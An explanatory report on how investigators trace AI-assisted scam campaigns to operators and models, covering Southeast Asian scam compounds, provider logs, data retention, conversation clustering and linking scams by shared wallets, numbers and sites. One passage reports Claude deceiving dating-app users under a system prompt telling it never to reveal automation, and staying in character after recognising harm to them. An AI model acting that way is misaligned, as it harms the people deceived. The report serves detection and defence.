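# Tracing AI-enabled fraud campaigns to their operators and the models they use

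## What is an AI-enabled fraud campaign, and what does it mean to trace one?

An AI-enabled fraud campaign is a set of scams that one person or coordinated group runs with help from artificial intelligence models. That person or group is the operator, as distinct from the workers who send the messages. The scams usually share tools, scripts or payment routes. The AI is often an ordinary commercial chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which scammers use to write, translate and illustrate what their victims see. Tracing a campaign means working back from a visible piece of it, such as a text message or a payment, to the other scams in the campaign and then to the people who run it. Investigators may also want to identify the AI model that produced the material, which requires different evidence.

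A provider runs an AI model and offers paid or free access to it. A platform is a service where scammers reach victims, such as a messaging app, a social network, a dating service or an app store. Google and Meta are both providers and platforms, but a company learns different things in each role.

### The three stages of a scam

Organised scams follow a routine much older than AI. OpenAI's investigators divide it into three stages: the ping, when scammers make cold contact; the zing, when they stir up an emotion such as love, excitement or alarm; and the sting, when they take the money.

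OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a campaign that the company named "Wrong Number", a task scam in which victims take a job doing trivial online chores and then have to pay to collect their wages. The scammers sent one of their text messages to an apparently random set of British mobile numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. They offered more than $5 for a single "like" on TikTok, although some online sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

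In the zing, the scammers gave recruits instructions about tasks, mixed with talk of bonuses. Some recruits saw a running total of their supposed earnings or received a small real payment. One of the scammers asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which invented people discussed how much they were making. In the sting, the scammers told recruits to pay a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, pay a "handling fee", or buy cryptocurrency and forward it to a "merchant" for later reimbursement.

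The scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate. They pasted in a victim's message, read the Chinese translation, wrote a reply in Chinese and had the model translate it into English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German or Haitian Creole. The stock greetings on WhatsApp did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. A single victim could therefore read an opening text that ChatGPT wrote, greetings that it apparently did not write, and then its translations of a Chinese speaker's replies.

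OpenAI judged that the users were "likely" in Cambodia. Its investigators found "employees" demanding refunds and real users defending the fake companies on social media, but they had no way to add up the losses.

### Who does the work, and where AI comes in

Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, more than to any other kind of online fraud. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), organised criminal groups in Southeast Asia run most of these scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best description of how those groups divide the work. It studies "romance-baiting", in which a scammer builds an intimate friendship over weeks of texting and then steers the victim to a fake investment site. The study draws on interviews with 145 insiders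 and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held higher positions: team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists.

A compound provides offices, dormitories and food, and may house several "companies", each with its own human resources department and training. Workers follow playbooks and have strict quotas. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff only made contact with victims and built trust. They then had to hand each trusting victim to a senior colleague, who took the money. The remaining 13% handled this last stage, along with management, laundering and technical work. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the staffing data came from that one division. Some of the equipment is sold ready-made. One trafficked worker had heard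 from a team leader that a replica trading site, including its source code, cost a little over $200.

As the model's provider, OpenAI saw a similar arrangement in "Date Bait", a fake dating agency that very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network with a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team". ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and drafted daily reports that listed each victim with the sum the scammers hoped to take at the end. The model did this office work as well as talking to victims, and investigators can often learn more from the office work.

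From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 insiders they asked said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work, and 30 described instructions to reach it through a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. Their bosses told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The workers used the chatbot by copying and pasting, mainly to polish the tone of drafts, translate, and draft replies from a victim's chat history. A minority had seen trials of greater automation, such as generating variations on the "wrong number" greeting or having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam that ran from start to finish without people. Insiders said this was mainly because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a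 model.

The result of 34 out of 34 is strong evidence that chatbot use was routine in the compounds the interviewees knew. It does not give a rate for the fraud industry as a whole, because the researchers found the interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and all the fieldwork concerned Southeast Asia.

The copy-and-paste routine may already be out of date. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), a report by the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a single month, using specialised software built on American AI models. The reporters found that such tools, which rely chiefly on ChatGPT and Gemini, let scammers work across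 dozens of languages and let managers watch their staff. The investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked scam-centre files and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers (Kinetz, 2026, *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*). This change matters for tracing because the software's maker may hold the account with the AI provider, in which case the activity on one account could come from many unrelated scam teams.

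Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could do the trust-building in a scam by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, believing both were people. One was a person with six hours of training in scam tactics, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both since superseded. The program added typing delays and small mistakes to seem human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the program more.

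Those numbers come from a tiny sample, drawn mostly from a university community. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so they could not ignore the messages as most targets do. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. And the two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which could account for some of the gap. The experiment makes it plausible that a model can keep up a false friendship for a week, but it did not measure how many real victims would then pay.

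The researchers also generated 250 romance-baiting conversations covering the stages before any request for money, and ran them through moderation filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters correctly identified none of them and flagged only innocent lines. But Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of a comparable set of tax scams, which use urgent, threatening language. A romance scam reads like a friendship in its early weeks, so investigators can rarely learn much from the wording of one message. They need the accounts, payments and repeated patterns around it.

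### How much money is involved

The latest official US figures for fraud involving AI come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which first marked complaints that mention AI for 2025. It counted 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. In total, IC3 received about a million complaints of online crime that year, with losses of $20.9 billion.

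The label means only that the complaint refers to AI, which distorts the count in both directions. A victim who never suspected a chatbot will not mention one. The FBI compares the $632 million with the more than $8 billion that people lost to investment scams of every kind, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But a complaint about a bogus "AI trading robot" would qualify even if people wrote the entire sales pitch. A few of the complaints concern harassment or malware, which are not fraud in the usual sense. There is also no earlier year to compare the total with.

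Reported losses leave out victims who never complain. Americans reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025. In *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, Ash (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,173 adults that put that year's losses at $68 billion, more than four times as much. The FTC's estimate for 2024, which allows for unreported cases, was close to $200 billion, according to Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026). The wide gap between these estimates is a reason not to rely on any of them.

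Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-related losses at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure of $893 million. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so its AI estimate looks like the FBI's count scaled up for under-reporting. If so, it still depends on victims having noticed the AI. The FBI's figure is best read as the losses of people who complained to the FBI and happened to mention AI. It doesn't show which model was involved or how many campaigns were behind the complaints.

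### What counts as tracing

An attribution is a judgement about who or what produced an activity, made with a stated level of confidence. Operator attribution links the activity to a group, place, organisation or named person, and can stop at any of these levels.

Suppose a provider notices an account translating chats in which strangers pay "deposits" to keep their jobs rating hotels. It can immediately decide that this *account* breaks its rules and close it. A search for the fake employer's name then turns up eleven more accounts and two websites. Together these form a *cluster*, a set of accounts, websites or messages that evidence links, whether or not anyone knows who is behind them. They might all belong to one *campaign*, or two rival gangs might have bought the same script. A cryptocurrency exchange then finds that victims of the hotel job and of a fake trading site followed identical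 payment instructions and paid into wallets controlled by one customer, so a single campaign is more likely. Connection records show that the scammers' devices were in an office block in a border town. Investigators now have a *place*, but four companies rent floors there and nobody can say which *organisation* was responsible. A year later, police arrest the man who cashed out the wallets. Investigators now have a *named person*, but he may be a hired launderer who has never met the operator.

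None of this shows who or what wrote the first text message, because the banned account only translated replies. A worker might have typed the message or taken it from another company's chatbot. Deciding between these is *model attribution*, which means identifying which AI model, or which company's service, produced a piece of material or ran a scam chatbot. This can happen before the operator is identified. In the invented case, the provider knew from the start that its own model had translated the chats, but didn't yet know who was using it. A campaign may also involve several models, since OpenAI has observed that the people it investigates may use different ones at different points in their work.

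Real investigations have stopped at each of these levels. In its June 2025 report, OpenAI described fraudulent job applicants whose methods resembled those of North Korean schemes, but it could not determine their locations or nationalities. For "Wrong Number", it named a country but qualified the attribution as "likely". It linked political comment-spamming in the Philippines to a marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc.

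Governments usually do the naming and charging. The Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announces charges against two Chinese nationals. The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026) describes a joint operation by American, Dubai and Chinese police that also led to charges against alleged managers and recruiters. An arrest alone does not identify an operator, because the person at the keyboard may be a trafficking victim.

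### Who holds which evidence

The evidence for these judgements sits with different companies and agencies, and each has only part of it.

| Holder | What it typically has | What it typically lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Its own logs of accounts, payments, connections, prompts and replies | Whether a message reached anyone, and whether the victim paid |
| Platform | Profiles, adverts, contacts and group memberships; messages, if it can read them | What the scammer did in other apps, and where the money went |
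| Telephone or internet company | Phone numbers, the route a text took, device connections | The content of encrypted chats |
| Bank or cryptocurrency exchange | Customers' identities, transfers, victims' reports of fraud | The conversation that led to the payment |
| Police and prosecutors | Complaints, seized devices, legal power to demand records | Cases nobody reports, and easy reach into other countries |

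Payment records are important evidence in this kind of fraud. Complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the FBI's $893 million AI figure. Anyone can follow transfers between wallets on most public blockchains, but connecting a wallet to a name usually requires an exchange's customer records. Banks also hear from victims who never contact the police. According to a ConsumerAffairs article on the Gallup survey, more than half of victims told their bank or financial institution, while only a small share went to local police or a federal agency.

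A widower whom Fortune calls Simon lost $800,000 to a fictitious woman named "Emily." He reported the crime to his local police and the FBI, but he says nothing came of it, and he has not recovered his money. Reporters who took up his case used wallet addresses and a cache of leaked documents to trace the money to a compound in Myanmar and find Emily's fake profile, along with hundreds of pages of conversations that Simon had thought were encrypted. By then, local authorities had destroyed much of the compound, and many of the operations there had moved elsewhere.

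## What can an AI company see in its own records?

A company that runs a chatbot usually keeps what people typed and what the model replied, along with details of each account, payment and internet connection. Many scam workers use one chatbot both to deceive victims and to communicate with their bosses, so these logs can reveal more about a scam than a dating site's records, which show only what the victim sees.

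### What the logs contain

Registration records hold the details a customer gave when opening the account, and billing records show how the customer paid. OpenAI's documentation for API customers groups both with usage statistics and support requests as "system data", separate from "customer content", which includes prompts and replies. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also mention device identifiers, cookies, IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) and a record of each time a safety filter was triggered.

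These records are better for linking accounts to each other than for identifying the people behind them, since fraudsters can sign up with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account opened with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The logins came through proxies, or relay servers, that a banned "account farm" had also used. But the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so the account holder was not the person writing the prompts.

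Connection records can suggest a user's region, but a VPN hides the true address. Investigators then look at when the account is active and what language its user writes in. OpenAI did this with some accounts that drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users connected through VPNs, worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours and wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, whereas Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland. The working hours were weak evidence for this, because Hong Kong is in the same time zone. Singapore and Malaysia also share that time zone, and simplified characters are common there, so the hours and the script don't rule out either country.

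Prompts and replies are the most informative records. They can show what a user wanted, which language the user thinks in, and what a victim wrote back, if the user pasted it in. They also show whether the company's own model produced a particular text or image. When a gang posing as lawyers used ChatGPT to make a fake New York bar association card, OpenAI had both the request and the image, but could not tell from them whether any victim saw the card. Uploaded files need more caution, because a letter that a scammer uploads may have been written by a person or another company's model.

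Customers who connect their own software through an API usually send a system prompt, which contains instructions that set the model's role in every conversation. The prompt may lay out a chatbot's whole routine, including things the bot must never admit. But the provider's customer is the software's owner, so the provider may know nothing about the people chatting with the bot except what they write.

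### From a first lead to a ban

An investigation starts with an automated flag or a tip from a user or another company. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists the automated tools: classifiers (models that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files). The "Wrong Number" case instead began when the scammers texted an OpenAI investigator.

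A person then looks at what the software or the informant found. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, staff may review a project on the Gemini API if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", and they confirm or correct the classifier's result. This matters for fraud because filters can flag the wrong lines, as Gressel and colleagues found.

If the account looks fraudulent, investigators search the logs for others like it. They might look for the same fake company name in pasted messages, the same payment card, or the same proxy, if few honest customers use it. One shared trait can easily be a coincidence, as when two strangers use the same VPN, so investigators need several. Providers publish little about their search rules, presumably because scammers would use them to avoid detection.

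OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI's investigators to a network of ChatGPT accounts used for investment, romance and gambling scams, as well as one in which workers impersonated police and demanded fines. A search for just one type of scam could have missed most of this activity. The users also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, translate discussions of visa overstays, and make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights and meals. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

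Next, the investigators decide how confident they are. OpenAI judged that this network "very likely" originated in Cambodia and was "likely" operating in or around Poipet, a border city known for scam compounds. The claim about the city warrants weaker wording because it is more specific but rests on the same evidence.

OpenAI then banned the Poipet accounts, gave indicators to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the users to return. Google may email customers or limit or suspend their access before banning them. Both companies allow appeals, which a customer would need if a shared connection wrongly linked them to a network.

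### "Date Bait"

OpenAI's February 2026 account of "Date Bait", a fake dating agency, gives the fullest picture of what these records can hold. The company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer that together ran a romance scam with a task scam inside it.

The scammers began with advertisements for "Klub Romantis", supposedly a high-end dating and escort service. They used ChatGPT to write the text and make the logo, then paid to show the ads on social media to Indonesian men, choosing keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining". A link led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and relationships, then sent him to Telegram with a promo code.

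On Telegram, human workers using ChatGPT shared the receptionist's role with software that ran through the API. The messages grew more romantic and sexual, and the receptionist invited the man to join a platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious clients on completing "missions" and winning prizes. A "mentor" then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete missions of his own. Each mission cost more than the last and might require him to buy a "VIP card", support a "chosen girl" in a competition or pay a hotel deposit.

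The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill", and they invented "compensation settlements" or "verification deposits" to justify it. In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a made-up data-processing error. (OpenAI's caption gives this as $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar it is about $1,200.) Once a man had paid as much as he could, they blocked him and marked his case closed.

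The scammers also used ChatGPT to help run their office. They asked it how to connect their software to OpenAI's API, update the fake dating site and analyse their accounts. The daily reports it drafted for them gave each victim's status, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value. A few users said they were scam workers in Cambodia, and at least one gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

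Some of OpenAI's conclusions are firmer than others. It can be sure that its model made the logo and wrote the reports, because it has the requests and the results. It concluded that the scam was partly automated from the API customer's traffic, alongside the ChatGPT accounts that people operated by hand. It learned about the departments and the division of labour from the reports and from the messages that supervisors and workers had translated. That is good evidence because the scammers wrote those messages for each other, although a worker might exaggerate a victim's prospects to please a boss.

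OpenAI could see less of what happened on Telegram. It used messages the scammers pasted into ChatGPT to infer that they blocked men who had paid in full. It says the scammers were "very likely" in Cambodia, citing users who identified themselves and the similarity to publicly reported scam operations there. Someone asking for tax advice has some reason to be truthful about their job, but OpenAI does not say whether connection records also pointed to Cambodia. It also does not explain how it linked the API customer to the ChatGPT accounts. The estimates of hundreds of targets and thousands of dollars a day come from the scammers' own inputs, and OpenAI could not verify them. The report does not name an operator.

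### Finding patterns across many conversations

Most scammers reveal less than the ones behind "Date Bait". If each conversation looks innocent, a company has to look for patterns across more conversations than its staff could read. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, which its researchers described in *Clio* (2024). The system was designed to study how people use the company's chatbot, Claude, without exposing individual users.

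Clio first has a model write short descriptions of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user asked for, and instructs it to leave out personal details. A second model turns one description of each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then uses the embeddings to sort the conversations into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

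The system discards groups that contain few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives the example of a cut-off that removes groups with fewer than 50 chats. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final one grades how well the summary protects privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. Analysts then browse a map of the results, moving from broad headings such as "Writing assistance" to narrow ones such as "Assistance writing a dark comedy". They can also colour the map by language or conversation length.

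The Clio papers call these groups of similar conversations clusters, but investigators use that word for accounts that evidence has linked. Several thousand chats in which someone flatters a stranger in Indonesian would probably stand out on the map, even if no single chat broke a rule. The same group might also include novelists, lonely people and users of legitimate companion apps, so an investigator would still need account and connection records to separate them from any scammers. The minimum group size that protects ordinary users would also hide a small gang.

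### How long the records last

A company can only search the records it still has. The main retention rules for personal accounts are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic covers business customers in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's rules for its cloud service differ from those for its Gemini API.

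| Service | Ordinary prompts and replies | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; temporary chats for up to 30 days | Longer for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI's API (OpenAI) | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; none for approved zero-retention customers |
| Claude, personal plans (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats for up to 2 years; up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
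| Anthropic's API (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days | Flagged chats for up to 2 years; none for approved zero-retention customers on most models |
| Gemini API and AI Studio (Google) | 55 days | None listed |
| Google Cloud's AI services (Google) | No abuse log unless a classifier flags something, then prompts for up to 90 days | Many large customers exempt; everything for up to 30 days on "Advanced AI" models |

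A scam worker who uses an ordinary ChatGPT account and never clears the history can leave months or years of evidence. Automated scams that use an API leave much less. A romance scam often takes weeks to reach the first payment, and the victim may not report it until long after that. By then, if logs are deleted after 30 days, the early conversations will be gone unless a classifier flagged them. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' scores for flagged conversations for up to seven years, so it may still know that a chat looked suspicious long after deleting the chat.

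Under zero data retention, the provider agrees not to store a business customer's prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to apply for it. The provider still keeps some records. OpenAI's terms exclude customer content from its abuse logs, but they don't count system data, such as billing information, as customer content. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results and makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse. An investigator might therefore see that a customer had set off a classifier hundreds of times but be unable to read the customer's prompts.

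OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read it. But it has to tell the customer in writing first, which would also warn a guilty customer. These rules don't apply to images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for review whatever the customer's terms.

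Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the Mythos and Fable families, including the versions released in November. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models for internal work without data retention while Anthropic introduces a replacement system.

The 30-day retention rule may do little to help with fraud, because it doesn't cover Claude's less capable models. Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse it described between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos models. Its fraud case used the less capable models, which are good enough for scammers to flatter someone.

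### The privacy objection

A provider has to scan the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong to find a few scammers. Those conversations may include medical worries, legal advice or a company's unpublished plans, and staff may read some of them. The consequences can go beyond a closed account. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's reviewers can refer a user to the police if they judge that the person is an imminent threat to others.

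A summary can omit every name and still reveal something about one of the people whose conversations it covers. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from the output of a system like Clio, and *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for similar leaks in summaries of grouped conversations.

The providers reply that they can't see some patterns without stored data and that they can restrict who has access to it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. These are sensible controls on curious or careless staff, but they don't address objections to the scanning itself.

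Many businesses were also dissatisfied because they had promised their own clients confidentiality. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that over the summer, Anthropic defended mandatory retention as essential while admitting that it would be unpopular, whereas OpenAI promised to keep zero retention and announced a system called Private Safety Processing.

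OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a design in which the customer keeps its content on its own servers, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. Automated systems look for patterns across related conversations, as Clio did, but here they aim to catch misuse by a particular customer. If they find something, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how severe it is. The customer sees the full alert and can choose whether to share more with OpenAI.

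Anthropic announced its own version in September. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that detection requires comparing data "across time and accounts", but Anthropic lets customers store that data in their own cloud. Automated systems analyse it and send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate.

Both arrangements make sense for a bank whose API key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know and will cooperate. If the customer is running the scam, a flag that goes only to the customer doesn't help anyone else. OpenAI's version gives the provider a category and a severity level, which is enough to suspend an account. But with only that information, OpenAI's investigators could not have found the "kill" values or the department names in "Date Bait", and would have had little to pass to the police.

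For now, this mostly limits investigations of businesses. OpenAI's new system does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, and Anthropic also designed its system for companies. Ordinary users get weaker privacy protection, which helps investigators because many scam workers use ordinary accounts, but is harder to justify to the other people who use them.

### What the records miss

Some requests made for fraud are harmless in themselves. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes accounts that translated short comments between Urdu and English for a fake-job scheme, but many honest people need similar translations. An investigator can treat the comments as evidence only after seeing many of them together or learning their purpose from another source.

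A much larger case shows that a company can miss the deception even when its model writes most of the messages. Anthropic found that a China-based app studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people on a service that the studio advertised as fully human. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, and the studio's software tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio also hired real people to make video calls and follow users on social media. There was roughly one real profile for every three false ones.

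The system prompt included instructions never to reveal that the personas were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls, but it still read like the prompt for an ordinary companion or role-play app, whose users know they are talking to software. Users had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting, but they paid outside the conversation. Anthropic concluded that the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the exchanges it sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

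The evidence Anthropic published came from the context surrounding the conversations. It included a proxy server that carried the studio's traffic, many throwaway organisations, accounts belonging to the studio's employees, and developer documents describing a feature that switched on only while app stores were reviewing the apps.

The operation also used models other than Claude. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for the hired workers and rated the attractiveness of faces, and a third model edited the profile pictures. Each provider could see only its own part, so a company that just received requests to edit portraits would have had little reason to suspect fraud. Anthropic therefore passed its findings to the other providers.

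Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and its developer then has no log of what it writes. The bosses in Gressel and colleagues' study avoided Chinese chatbots because they feared government surveillance, but running a private copy of a Chinese model would largely remove that worry.

The clearest example so far comes from political manipulation. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which showed OpenAI that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort used AI models running on the group's own computers.

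## How are separate scams linked to one campaign?

Most investigators never see a provider's logs, so they have to work from what scammers show their victims, such as a phone number, a website, a payment wallet, or a name and face. Each of these is an indicator, a trace that other people can search for. An indicator that turns up in two scams is a reused asset. The two scams may belong to the same campaign, or two gangs may have bought the same website from the same seller, and most of the difficulty is in telling these cases apart.

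### Collecting the traces

People who recognise and report a scam text can pass on its phone number and wording, but not the wallet where victims send deposits. *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) describes a system that gets further by posing as a victim. It took phone numbers from public reporting sites and messages forwarded by colleagues, then used a language model to answer the fake recruiters behind them. The model kept to one invented biography in each conversation. Other software opened an account on the fake employer's website and asked "customer support" where to send a deposit. People watched the chats and took over when the model's replies might have made a scammer suspicious.

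Between April 2025 and January 2026, the system contacted 7,028 numbers and got answers from 1,901. It collected 354 different Bitcoin and Ethereum addresses, which the researchers estimate had received about $12.3 million. Many kinds of asset appeared more than once.

| Asset | Example of reuse |
|---|---|
| Opening message | 600 identical texts, once the researchers had removed names and brands |
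| Recruiter's name | "Jasmine Martine", 312 times |
| Website design | The same home page on 42 of 218 sites |
| Server | 12 of 135 sites at a single internet address in Japan |
| Domain | One domain in messages from 13 scammers |
| Wallet | One Ethereum address, nine times |

Counting domains would have overstated the number of separate scams. One web address sent each visitor to a different subdomain, but all those subdomains belonged to two domains on the same server.

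### Joining scams that share an asset

Investigators can use these matches to draw a graph. Each scam report becomes a point, and a line joins any two reports that share a phone number, domain, email address or IP address. Investigators then look for connected components, which are groups of points joined by some chain of lines. If reports A and B share a phone number, and B and C share an email address, all three are in one component even if A and C share none of these details.

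Ma, Yanai and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios*, did this with reports to BBB Scam Tracker, a public website where people describe scams they have met. Their collection held 102,054 reports from February 2024 to October 2025. They linked over 30% of incidents to potential campaigns. The largest component had 3,809 reports, $560,000 in reported losses and 1,116 shared phone numbers. (The paper calls this more than 10% of all incidents, but it is under 4% of the full collection, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set.)

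That component included all 18 types of scam that the researchers distinguish, from fake charities to sextortion. One organisation might run all of these, but a few bad links joining several unrelated groups would produce the same result. The fifth-largest component gives some reason to suspect bad links. Many of its 287 reports are linked through two IP addresses belonging to Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses. Shopify serves huge numbers of shops from the same few addresses, so two sites that share one may be otherwise unrelated. A single email address connects these shops to another group of sites on Alibaba's cloud service. The email address is decent evidence of a link for the shops that used it, but not for the others.

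Victims' reports can also create false links between scams. A victim may report the real phone number of the bank that the scammer impersonated, or a number that the scammer faked on caller ID. A popular bank's helpline number could then link hundreds of scams that have nothing else in common.

The obvious remedy is to ignore assets that honest people also use. *Cybersquatting in Web3* (2025), a study of counterfeit NFTs (digital collectables recorded on a blockchain), excluded any web link that also appeared in an official collection. It grouped the fakes by the remaining links they shared, then by creator, and finally by the cryptocurrency exchange deposit addresses that the creators' wallets transacted with. An exchange usually gives each customer a separate deposit address, so two wallets that pay into the same one probably have the same owner. This produced 794 clusters, many centred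 on one link or creator.

Habits can also link scams that share no address. In address poisoning, a scammer sends a tiny payment from a wallet whose address resembles one the victim already uses, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong address. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) describes a cluster whose payments always had exactly five zeros after the decimal point. The money for these payments also followed a fixed route, from "distributor" wallets to "master" wallets to the wallets that contacted victims. Individual wallets tended to keep the same habits, which suggests software was sending the payments. An investigator who knows these habits may recognise the next set of wallets, even after the scammers have passed their money through a service that hides its origin.

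### Matching near-copies

Scammers change names, brands and colours between scams, so a search for exact copies misses many related scams. Pitumpe and Rahmati found their 600 identical texts only after stripping out the parts that scammers swap. Jaccard similarity is a looser measure. It divides the number of distinct words that two messages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Clio uses to sort conversations, can match two messages that say the same thing in different words. For photographs, investigators can use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture.

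Investigators can also link scam websites by comparing their code. *EPhishCADE* (2025) describes two earlier methods. One uses a fingerprint of each file to measure what share of two sites' files are identical. The other counts the HTML tags on each page (the markers that define headings, boxes and buttons) and divides the number of differences by the total number of tags. The investigator sets a threshold for the method used, and treats two sites as related if their share of identical files is above it or their share of tag differences is below it.

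Fake login pages are hard to link to one campaign because they all copy the same few companies. *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-made login pages reproduce most of the HTML structure of the page they imitate, so two fake PayPal pages may look alike only because both copy PayPal. Details the scammer added, such as an odd file name or a spelling mistake, are better clues.

Lu and Butler (May 2026) tried text matching on a large scale in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, using screenshots that people posted to four Reddit forums about scams between June 2020 and December 2025. They used software to extract the text from the images and join conversations that ran over several screenshots. The resulting 175,430 message exchanges contained 16,745 phone numbers and 31,288 web links. The researchers turned the messages into embeddings, sorted them into groups, labelled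 the groups by hand and searched each one for tighter subgroups.

Some of the subgroups were nearly uniform. Fake parcel notices scored 96% on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and they differed mainly in the courier's name. Offers of part-time work reviewing hotels used a long script that was identical across screenshots. But these rigid templates made up less than 5% of the messages. The rest were alike in meaning but not in sentence structure.

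Romance and "wrong number" scams had no strongly templated subgroups, because the scammer adapts to what the victim says. These scams are also spreading. Posts about scams that depend on a reply, as these do, roughly doubled every year, while posts about scams that depend on a link grew by 57% a year. Some of that growth may come from more people posting.

This study groups scams by type, not by campaign. Many gangs could send the same parcel notice, and the researchers had no list of known operators to check the groups against. The people who post on these forums are mostly young English speakers in the United States and Canada, and they often black out the phone numbers. The study's claims about where numbers come from also need care. It counts 1,043 numbers as Philippine based on the country codes +63 and +61, but +61 is Australia's code. It also gives two different figures for the Philippine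 share of numbers in one road-toll scam, 100% and 54%.

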